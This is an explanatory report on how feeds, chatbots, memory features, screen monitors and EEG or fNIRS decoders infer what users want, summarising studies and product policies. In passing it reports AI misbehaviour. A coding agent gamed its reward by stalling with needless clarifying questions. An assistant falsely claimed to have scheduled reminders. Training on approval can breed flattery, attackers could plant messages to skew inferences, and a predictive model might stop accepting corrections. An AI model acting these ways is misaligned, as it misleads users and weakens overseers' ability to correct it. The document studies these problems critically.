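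The predicted answer is one of many inputs and modestly raises or lowers a video's ranking. In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that adding survey-based predictions to the final stage of a platform's ranking also raised engagement, improved retention and reduced low-quality content. These results suggest that a platform can ask people what they value without losing their attention.

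However, the Reels trial partly judged the model by the same survey used to train it. Asking whether a video matches someone's interests also misses the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe between impulse and considered preference. Someone who has just eaten a whole bowl of crisps could truthfully say that they matched her interests, even if she wishes she had stopped sooner.

### Telling the feed what to show

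Platforms have recently begun to let users type what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a control for its short videos that shows users an AI-generated summary of their inferred interests and lets them ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed. The father in Google's example could open such a list, find golf on it and ask for less. The feed would still infer his interests from his behavior, but he could see some of what it had inferred.

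Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users adjust their feeds by posting public requests. A user writes "Dear Algo" followed by what she wants more or less of, and her feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. Public requests may suit someone following a basketball game better than someone who wants to stop seeing posts about dieting and would rather not say so in public. The announcement doesn't include figures on how many people use the feature or whether they like their feeds better afterwards.

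Academic systems give users more control. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one that lets people re-rank a feed by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. In *PILOT* (2025), the ranking depends only on the available posts, the user's rules, a sorting setting and the time, so clicks have no effect on it. The system also records how it ranked each post and uses that record to explain the result to the user. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests whether people can recognise a feed that follows the values they chose. Such a feed is harder to recognise when they choose several values at once, because the values can conflict. A feed could also pass this test without making anyone better off.

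The main practical obstacle is that few people use feed controls. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users overwhelmingly want more say over their feeds, but on most platforms only a few percent use any ranking control beyond following accounts. At the 2024 workshop, some participants hoped that typed requests would help, while others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them.

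Much of what usage logs record can be the effect of default settings, so a platform that relied on them might mistakenly conclude that people don't care about control. An internal Meta document from 2021 suggests how large this effect can be: 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hid like counts when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default.

It will be hard to measure whether any of these controls make people better off. Even large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so only a very large trial could detect a small benefit.

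## What chatbots infer from conversations, memory and screen activity

A feed mostly logs clicks and viewing times, while a chatbot logs sentences, many of them about its last answer. Suppose the traveller asks for three hotels in Lisbon, gets an essay on the city's neighbourhoods, and types "just the names, please". Within that conversation, her message is a correction, so it counts as asking. If the company later trains a model on the message, or stores a note that she likes short answers, the company is reading her, because she only wanted the names.

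Training changes how the model answers everyone. A memory feature stores information about one user for later conversations without changing the model. Some assistants also use email, web pages or whatever is on the screen.

### How a complaint becomes a label

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out. A language model labels the messages in each conversation, and researchers then turn the labels into training examples.

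| The user's next message | What the labeller infers | What training can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, thanks" | The answer was good | Make such answers more likely |
| The same request in other words | The answer missed the point | Make such answers less likely |
| "The second hotel has closed" | The answer contained a mistake | Prefer a corrected answer to the original |
| "Can you add prices?" | The answer left something out | Prefer a fuller answer to the original |

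Any of these inferences can be wrong. The traveller may want prices because the names were just what she needed and she is ready for the next step.

Users often give this kind of feedback. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their logs. In about 26.5% of the messages, users retried an earlier request and included some feedback. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, though the average conversation lasts only two or three turns.

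Liu and colleagues labelled user feedback by hand in about a hundred conversations. In their WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same task, and it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, while 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. So a company that labels its logs automatically may miss most of the complaints in them.

Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for answering something it should have refused, or encouraging it to go further. This is another reason praise is a poor guide. Training on approval can also teach a model to flatter.

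### Whether the labels improve the model

Liu and colleagues tested this on 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They had a stronger model answer each original request again, once with access to the complaint and once without, then trained small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, one small model's score rose from 6.09 to 6.38 after training on the answers written without the complaints, and to 6.86 after training on those written with them. On WildBench, where the questions are longer and harder, the same model's score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 without the complaints but fell to 23.4 with them.

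One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got larger gains. They had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers based on what the user said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. This raised its score on their test of how users would rate it by 23.4 points when the training data was filtered, but by only 2.5 points when it wasn't. A separate scoring model filtered out rewrites it rated below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples, so a user's complaint affected training only if the resulting rewrite passed this check. The model also improved more when trained on conversations from 1,268 users than on the same amount of data from ten.

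Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels. Their method computes how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, then computes this again with the user's next message added to the prompt:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the conversation and her next message) − log P(word, given the conversation alone)

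In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that she asked for only YES or NO. Given this complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them drops from 0.5 to 0.05, its signal is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If she had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would have barely changed, so the model would have learned almost nothing from her message.

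The method produces modest gains when used on real conversations. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for their feedback, an open model with 8 billion parameters won 51.9% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, up from 49.3%. When trained on 14,000 conversations chosen at random, it won 50.7%, and its score on difficult maths and coding problems fell slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to push the model into bad behaviour.

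### The dispute over noise

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) respond to the claim that user feedback in conversations is too noisy to be much use in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They gave two models unsatisfactory answers from real conversations and asked for improved versions, either showing them the user's complaint or leaving it out. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%.

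They blame the weak results of earlier work on the language models that researchers use as judges. In cases where only the answer written with the complaint had solved the user's problem, their judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The judge saw only the original request, which makes this result less surprising. Liu and colleagues had already found a similar effect. Their scoring model preferred answers written with the complaint 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint and 48% when it could.

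That is still no better than a coin toss. The figures from real conversations are also shaky, because the model used to judge whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Better evidence comes from answers that Don-Yehiya and colleagues damaged on purpose, for instance by swapping cause and effect. For these answers, agreement was 0.81, and feedback raised the share repaired from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

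A complaint clearly helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but results are mixed on whether training on many complaints improves answers for the next user. Part of the difficulty is that many complaints are personal. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A model trained on that correction might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model as a filter, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question.

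### Learning from edits

Users of writing and coding assistants often fix the text without complaining. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one such edit can provide three kinds of label. Suppose an assistant opens an email to a hotel with "Hey, quick question", and the traveller changes this to "Dear Ms Costa". Her version is an example for the model to imitate, the two versions form a pair in which she prefers hers, and the amount she changed measures how far the draft was from acceptable.

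The labels fail in different ways. If she fixed only the worst sentence, a model that imitates her version also learns the mediocre sentences she left alone. Training on the draft paired with her version avoids this, since it assumes only that her version is better. If the label is the amount of editing, an untouched draft counts as perfect, even though she may have been in a hurry. Misra and colleagues train a separate model for each kind of label, plus one on a mixture, then have the assistant try them and settle on the one whose drafts need the least editing. In their tests this did better than relying on any one label, but the users were simulated.

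Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its models on real users' reactions. It rewards its autocomplete model when a user accepts a suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for Composer, its coding agent, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

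The loop also led Composer to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't count against it, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The number of edits dropped sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Composer was trained by reading its users, but it asked too much, for reasons that had little to do with needing information, whereas the usual worry about value learners is that they will read when they should ask.

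### What assistants remember

The main assistants now store facts about individual users, such as a preference for vegan pasta. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's help pages. Its source for the default setting of Gemini's use of past chats is Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

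| Assistant | What it draws on | Is it on from the start? | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, files, and connected apps such as Gmail | The help page doesn't say for personal accounts | A summary, and a list of sources under some answers |
| Claude | Chats, and longer tasks the user hands to it in the cloud | Yes on personal plans, except for sensitive topics | A list of topics to read, edit or delete |
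| Gemini | Past chats, plus Gmail, Photos, search and YouTube history if the user connects them | Yes for past chats, no for connected apps | Chat history and a list of connected apps |

Defaults probably determine which settings most people end up with, as they did when Meta tested hiding like counts. Defaults also change. In August 2026, memory was off for members of Claude's business accounts until they turned it on, but according to Anthropic's help page, it is now on by default in most organisations created since 31 October.

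An assistant may use information that it doesn't show the user. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary can leave out details, and that the sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Google promises only that Gemini will try to explain which information it used, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't. A user who checks the summary may therefore miss errors in the memory.

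Deleting a chat may not remove a fact from a chatbot's memory. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to something less but doesn't delete it. To delete it, the user has to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or email that contains it. In Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. A Gemini user has to delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect the app that contains it, because Gemini can find it again from either source.

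If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, the assistant may create new memories from any old chats she didn't delete. Claude doesn't later add conversations held while its memory was paused. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to train its models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in settings.

Claude doesn't store sensitive facts, such as those about health, religion or politics, unless the user allows it, and it then displays a notice each time it saves one. It never stores some facts, including criminal history and immigration status. One drawback of these limits is that sensitive facts are often useful. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy who wants help planning meals. With the default setting, she has to mention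 the allergy every time.

### Chats as evidence for advertisers

These memory features mostly serve the person they describe. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. On 16 December 2025, it added these conversations to the likes, posts and follows its recommendation systems already used. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users when Meta announced the change, according to PPC Land (2025).

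Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can't opt out of this, though Meta excludes some conversations automatically. TechYes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising* lists the subjects Meta says it won't use, including health, religion, political views and sexual orientation. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* adds that WhatsApp conversations were also exempt at first.

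When the traveller asks Meta AI which part of Lisbon is quiet at night, her message is meant for the assistant, so using it to choose hotel advertisements counts as reading. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, so Meta may be able to read people who don't use Meta AI themselves.

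### Inferring a person from her screen

Chats include only what people choose to share with a chatbot. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can learn from anything a person does on a computer, usually through a stream of screenshots. The system records its inferences as plain sentences, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation from a friend appears on the screen, it might record that the user has been invited to a wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

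An auditing step first blocks material that the user probably wouldn't want recorded, such as bank details. A language model then explains what the remaining observations suggest about the user and proposes new sentences. The system searches its records for related sentences and revises the old and new ones together. In one example, it had recorded with confidence 6 out of 10 that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When the user then sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system inferred that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user and raised its confidence to 10. It also estimates how quickly each sentence will go out of date, so that "is debugging a memory leak" fades sooner than "is a PhD student".

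Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its sentences. They rated 76% of the sample as accurate, including all of the system's highest-confidence sentences. In a second study, five people let the system monitor their screens for five days and rated 79% of its sentences as accurate.

Shaikh and colleagues also describe the system as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. They measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

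Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one

The score was 0.17 for email and 0.28 for screens, where lower is better. Giving every sentence a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the result for screens. On email, a constant confidence of 76% would score about 0.18, nearly as good as the actual result. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true sentences, which Shaikh and colleagues consider the safer mistake. But an assistant that checked with the user whenever its confidence was low would ask about many things it already had right.

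Participants didn't always welcome accurate inferences. The system recorded that one participant was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs, and both agreed this was true. Some participants found such sentences funny or even reassuring, while one found them judgmental. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 sentences as violating their privacy, although these had passed the audit. One participant in the screen study was uncomfortable that the system had saved sensitive topics. It had apparently inferred that it could record them because she discussed them with other people.

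### What the assistant did unasked

The five people in the screen study used an assistant called Gumbo, which watched silently for a day and then began offering help they hadn't asked for. It planned one participant's cross-country move by working back from the moving date, accounting for the budget and the roommate, even though half of the messages with the roommate weren't in English. It noticed that another participant liked to start a research idea by outlining a paper, and produced an outline in the right format. For a participant who enjoyed planning trips, it suggested a few changes to a honeymoon schedule and left the planning to them.

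Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one person it had scheduled reminders for a game he wanted to watch during work, though it had no access to notifications. It also proposed things people had already done or were just finishing. Two of the five participants wanted to keep it afterwards. All five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, and one said he would never have installed it otherwise, so strangers might have been less forgiving.

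Commercial products have begun to do a narrower version of this. OpenAI lets ChatGPT build "browser memories" from summaries of the web pages a user visits. OpenAI blocks summaries on certain sensitive sites, deletes other summaries within seven days, and lets users view the memories or turn the feature off.

### When a stored preference meets a new request

An assistant that has inferred a preference still has to apply it in the right places. To test this, Jin and colleagues built WildChat UserEval from the histories of 100 WildChat users. They held back each user's last five conversations and had models answer the messages in them. A language model acting as judge summarised the user's preferences from the earlier history, then compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original on how well it suited that user and how well it followed the request.

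Some models also got a description of the user that they had inferred from the same history. For all five models tested, this description raised the score for personal fit by 1.3 to 7.9 points and lowered the score for following instructions by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The judge's overall rating still rose for four of the five. The losses are small, but their consistency suggests that a description of what someone usually wants can make a model follow that person's current request slightly less closely.

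The benchmark's judge infers the user's preferences from her logs, as the models do, so a model can score well by making the same mistake as the judge. Ten people compared answers and preferred the two models trained on user conversations to the untrained one in 73% and 74% of cases. But they were rating answers to other people's messages, and nobody asked the original users which answers they preferred.

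Reported failures show how wrong inferences arise and persist. One participant in the email study found that the system had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. Shaikh and colleagues point out that an attacker could send someone messages designed to change what their assistant infers about them. In the Gemini user's case, a genuine correction didn't last, and he kept getting steakhouse suggestions after saying he didn't usually eat steak. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains that details from one project keep turning up in another. The user wanted the assistant to keep the facts it had been told to save and stop drawing on old chats, but couldn't find the setting that used to allow this.

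Preferences can also change after the assistant has learned them. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then long, professional ones. Their model reversed what it had learned because the simulated user kept reacting and the model kept training on those reactions. A real user may put up with the old style for weeks without saying so, and an assistant that treats silence as approval would keep using it. One participant in the Gumbo study suggested that the system check with people before acting on an uncertain inference.

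## Reading preferences from brain signals

Clicks, chats and screenshots record what people do. Several laboratories are also trying to use brain activity as feedback that people don't have to give deliberately. If a headset could detect that the traveller dislikes a hotel as soon as she sees its photograph, the assistant wouldn't have to ask her or wait for her to scroll past.

### What the devices record

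| Method | What it measures | Timing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds | The skull blurs the signal, and muscle movements add noise |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, using infrared light | Lags by 5 to 7 seconds | Too slow to separate quick events |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, using a scanner | One image every couple of seconds, also with a lag | The person has to lie still in the scanner |
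| Implants | Electrical activity of neurons near the electrodes | Milliseconds | Surgery, and they cover only a small area |

Blood oxygen is an indirect measure. It shows which areas are working harder, but not what they are computing.

Much of the research on feedback uses error-related potentials, which are voltage changes that EEG detects when someone notices a mistake, including one made by a machine they are watching. The signals appear within a fraction of a second, and the person doesn't have to do anything to produce them.

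### From a signal to a reward

Researchers first record a person's brain responses to events that either they or the person have already labelled as good or bad. They then train a classifier, usually called a decoder, to distinguish the two kinds of response. Brain patterns differ between people and even between sessions with the same person, so this calibration usually has to include the person who will use the system. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* (2020) reports a typical accuracy of 65% to 95% for a single event.

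The decoder then gives each new event a probability of being an error, which the system turns into a reward. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, uses the simplest possible rule:

reward from the brain signal = 1 − P(she perceived an error, given the signal)

If the decoder outputs an error probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.2. The learning system combines this with any reward from the task and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total.

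Laboratory accuracy can overstate how well a decoder would work in daily life, because experiments usually contain about as many bad events as good ones. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time about both kinds, and an assistant makes 100 choices, of which five bother the user. The decoder flags four of those five, but also 19 of the 95 she was happy with, so 83% of its alarms are false. If the errors are independent, taking the majority result from three responses to the same choice would raise accuracy to about 90%.

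### The cursor experiment

In the best-known demonstration, *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), people in EEG caps watched a cursor jump around a grid of 16 points with a target in one corner. A computer decoded their brain response to each jump and became more likely to move the cursor in directions that had drawn favourable responses. The cursor headed for the target, although the participants didn't know they were steering it. Innovations Report's *Brain-Computer Interface* compares the set-up to a game in which children call out "hot" or "cold" to guide a blindfolded player.

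A machine learned a goal from people who had sent it no message, but the experimenters had chosen that goal and told the participants what it was. The size of the brain response reflected how far a jump departed from what the participant expected, given the target. It indicated how well each jump served an assigned goal, which is much less than indicating what people want when nobody has assigned them one.

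Thorsten Zander's company, Zander Labs, now develops the idea commercially. Its *Aligned Machines* advertises EEG hardware and a service that turns brain activity into training data and rewards for robots, self-driving cars and personal assistants. A German government agency signed a 30-million-euro contract with the company in 2023. Partners on that project have been refining electrode patches worn on the face, according to the German science news service idw. In *NAT'26*, Zander Labs promised a live demonstration of a chatbot that monitors its user's mental state, to be held at a conference in April 2026.

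The group's published results are more modest. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested whether a decoder calibrated on the cursor task also works in conversation. Two people each watched 534 cursor jumps and silently judged whether each one was acceptable. The decoder classified the jumps with 67% accuracy for one person and 64% for the other; accuracy above 56% was better than chance. Then an AI system showed them pictures and spoke sentences that ended in expected or odd words, such as a sentence about a woman who tastes mould in her soup.

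The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the odd words, and the researchers didn't analyse it further. They suggest that such a decoder needs some other way to identify the relevant moments, since in the cursor task it always had the timing of each jump. They also suspect that hearing a strange word isn't much like watching a cursor go the wrong way.

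### Satisfaction with images and text

Other groups have calibrated their decoders on reactions to AI output. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recorded EEG from ten people as each judged 130 AI-generated images. A participant read a prompt, saw the image for three seconds, pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and then judged it again. The best decoder predicted the answer with 80.68% accuracy, using EEG from the two seconds that ended just before the button press.

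Zhang and colleagues excluded every image on which a participant's two judgements differed, because ambivalence doesn't produce a clear brain response. That makes sense for training a decoder, but the accuracy figure therefore leaves out the cases in which people were unsure, which may be common in ordinary use.

The decoder then controlled an image generator. Whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator produced a new image. The brain signal showed only that the person was dissatisfied, so the language model had to guess why. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

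The main results compare the final image only with the first one, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the brain signal. If each new attempt had the same 65% chance of success, someone who rejected bad images by pressing a button would be satisfied 88% of the time after two attempts. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, a similar study from 2020, had a better control because its participants also judged images that the same system had produced from random feedback.

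The decoder learned from button presses, so at best it could reproduce what people would have said if asked. In the hotel example, a reading had to be more than 86% accurate to be worth more than asking. This decoder was 81% accurate, which is too low even before counting the trouble of wearing 64 electrodes. The calculation is different for someone who cannot speak or press a button because of motor neurone disease. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for such people, though all ten of their participants were healthy.

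A similar accuracy figure for text should be read with more caution. Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, recorded 30 people reading 50 chatbot answers each. The researchers chose answers that earlier raters had found especially good or bad. Their decoder distinguished "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" with 81% accuracy, but they excluded all milder ratings, nearly half of the data, and trained and tested the decoder on the same people. Since everyone read the same 50 answers, the decoder may have partly learned to recognise particular texts. Park and colleagues call the result a demonstration of feasibility, not an estimate of real-world accuracy.

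In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model on preferences inferred from EEG. They recorded EEG while annotators simply read text, inferred the annotators' preferences from it, and used these in place of the usual preference labels. On a task where the model had to write with a particular emotional tone, this worked about as well as explicit feedback. Tone is an easy test because readers mostly agree on whether a passage is cheerful. It is less clear whether the method would work for preferences that differ between readers.

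### Robots trained on brain signals

Kim used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting nearby objects. Rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions alone taught the arm almost nothing. With the brain signal added, it succeeded in 39% of attempts late in training. A reward that Kim designed by hand, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path, raised the success rate to 54%.

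However, nobody watched the simulated arm move. Kim replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, so the recordings can't reflect anyone's opinion of its movements. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a brain signal, but not that it can learn what an observer wants it to do.

It is also unclear how much weight such a signal should get. Kim tried three weights and got the best results with the largest, 0.7. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that chance may partly explain these differences.

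Work with fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen in the brain, has similar limits. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They used decoders to classify whether the machine was performing well. The average F1 score, which combines the share of bad moves a decoder catches with the share of flagged moves that are actually bad, was 67%. It fell to 46% when the decoders had to distinguish three levels of performance. Decoders worked considerably better on a new person after being calibrated with a little of that person's data.

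A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), trained a simulated robot using signals decoded from 21 people's prerecorded data. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made almost no difference, but the robot learned faster when the signal adjusted its Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Randomly flipping some of the decoder's outputs shrank this gain, so the signal was probably responsible for it.

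But in both fNIRS studies, a computer labeled moves as bad by comparing them with those of a program that already did the task well. The 2026 paper acknowledges that these labels may not match what the participants thought. A designer who has such a program doesn't need brain signals to train the robot. Brain signals would be useful where no such program exists, for instance when people disagree about how close to a wine glass a robot should reach. In those cases, the labels would have to come from the people themselves.

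### Caring about something without saying which way

The clearest evidence that a reaction can differ from a value comes from another of Zander's projects. Gherman and Zander (*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, 2025) used questionnaires to select people with egalitarian views, then showed them news clips about racism, immigration, women's rights and gay rights. After each clip, the participants read ten statements one word at a time. The last word determined each statement's moral stance. For example, a statement about Iranian women who don't cover their heads ended with "imprisoned".

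A decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy, using EEG recordings from 13 people. But the researchers could not train one to separate statements participants agreed with from statements they found offensive. Another decoder detected reactions to factual errors with 66% accuracy.

An assistant with the first decoder could detect that a subject matters to its user, but not which side she is on. The signal could still help the assistant decide when to ask her. If it acted on the signal alone, it might make the same mistake as a feed that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest.

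Even if a decoder could separate approval from disapproval, the assistant would still have to infer the traveller's values from her responses. She may wince at a hotel's price and still want the hotel, or enjoy a photograph of a rooftop pool she would never use. Her response also depends on what she expected to see and what she is trying to do at that moment. The assistant therefore needs assumptions about how her responses relate to her values, just as it needs assumptions to interpret her bookings.

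### Language models trained on moral brain scans

Brain scans of people making moral judgements might seem closer to what a value learner needs. Around 2023, a small group of researchers tested whether such scans could improve a language model's moral judgement. They used fMRI recordings made at MIT more than a decade earlier, while people read short stories about harmful, offensive or harmless acts and rated how wrong each act was.

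The group trained four language models, of an older and smaller kind than those behind chatbots, to predict from a story's text how active 1,024 regions of a reader's brain would be. They also trained each model on ETHICS, a set of questions about common-sense morality. They hoped that learning to predict the brain's response would lead a model to represent the stories more as people do, and so to answer the questions better. They compared these models with others trained on ETHICS alone.

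The researchers found no consistent improvement after about 450 training runs. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the standard test and 1 point on a harder one, both within the margin of error. The researchers reasonably don't regard this as strong evidence that the approach can't work, because the trained models' internal activity matched the brain recordings no better than the untrained models' did. The training therefore seems to have failed before it could affect moral judgement, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that resembled the brain more closely would judge better.

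The idea still has supporters. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, directly on human brain data.

### What speech decoders can do

If reactions reveal so little, a system might instead try to read the words people think. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) survey this field up to autumn 2026 in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. They warn that decoders that all produce text may do very different things. One may pick the most likely sentence from a list, another may transcribe the exact words, and another may reconstruct only the general meaning.

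The most impressive results come from implants in people with paralysis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man whose implant turns his attempts to speak into text and lets him move a cursor. After the researchers added the cursor, he used it for an average of two hours a day to write, browse the web and join video calls. By this report's definitions, this counts as asking, because he means the computer to receive what he says.

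Inner speech is a harder case. In 2025 Erin Kunz of Stanford University and colleagues reported, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, that they could decode sentences in real time while four people with implants only imagined saying them. Accuracy peaked at 74%, according to Scimex's *A brain-computer interface could decode the silent monologue in your head*. The same electrodes also picked up some words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine, such as numbers they counted silently during a task, which counts as reading.

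Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to stop a decoder from revealing speech that a person wants to keep private. The first trains the decoder to ignore imagined speech and respond only when the person tries to speak aloud, which works because the two produce measurably different brain activity. The second keeps the decoder off until the person imagines a password they are unlikely to think of by accident, such as "as above, so below". Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that both were extremely effective.

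Decoders that don't need surgery are much less capable. Zhang and colleagues used a yes-or-no signal because decoding open-ended thoughts from EEG isn't yet reliable enough for practical use. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Each person first had to spend many hours listening to stories in the scanner, and they could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

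So building a good decoder for a person's brain still requires her cooperation, but the silent counting suggests that using it afterwards may not always. But even a perfect transcript of her inner speech would consist of sentences, and people can be as confused or insincere in their heads as they are aloud.

### Whether brain data would help alignment

The philosopher Robert Long set out a case for brain data in 2021. AI systems have limited evidence from which to learn how people think and what they value. Someone who spends half an hour answering questions produces a few pages of text, while a recording of her brain over the same time would contain far more data. The recording might also be better data, because a model could learn from it to think about a question the way she does. Without it, the model might produce the same words through some inhuman process.

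Long suggested several uses for brain recordings. A model could learn to imitate a person's brain signals along with her words. People who judge an AI system's arguments could give it a detailed signal of approval or doubt instead of a yes or no. And a value learner could use the recordings to rule out some of the goals that fit a person's behaviour equally well. Steven Byrnes added that people react to things in many ways at once, finding them a bit funny, rather exciting and slightly gross, and can hardly rate their reactions on 15 scales at a time. But he said that some of the brain areas involved are deep inside the head, where recording is difficult, and he wasn't sure the extra scales would help.

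Long called the proposals sketchy and left open whether a decoded signal would be better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. The recent experiments allow a rough comparison. Zhang and colleagues' equipment recorded 64,000 numbers a second, but if people are equally likely to be satisfied or unsatisfied, a prediction that is 81% accurate provides only about 0.3 bits of information about a participant's answer. Pressing the button to answer provides 1 bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to 3.3 bits. A decoder for Byrnes's 15 scales would also need calibration, probably by asking people how funny or gross they found things.

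One commenter on Long's proposal raised a different worry, that more data about people might make current AI designs behave worse. The commenter thought the clearest example was the assistance game, where a machine that can predict a person accurately no longer has a reason to accept her corrections. The commenter wanted value-learning methods with a principled argument that more data leads to better outcomes.

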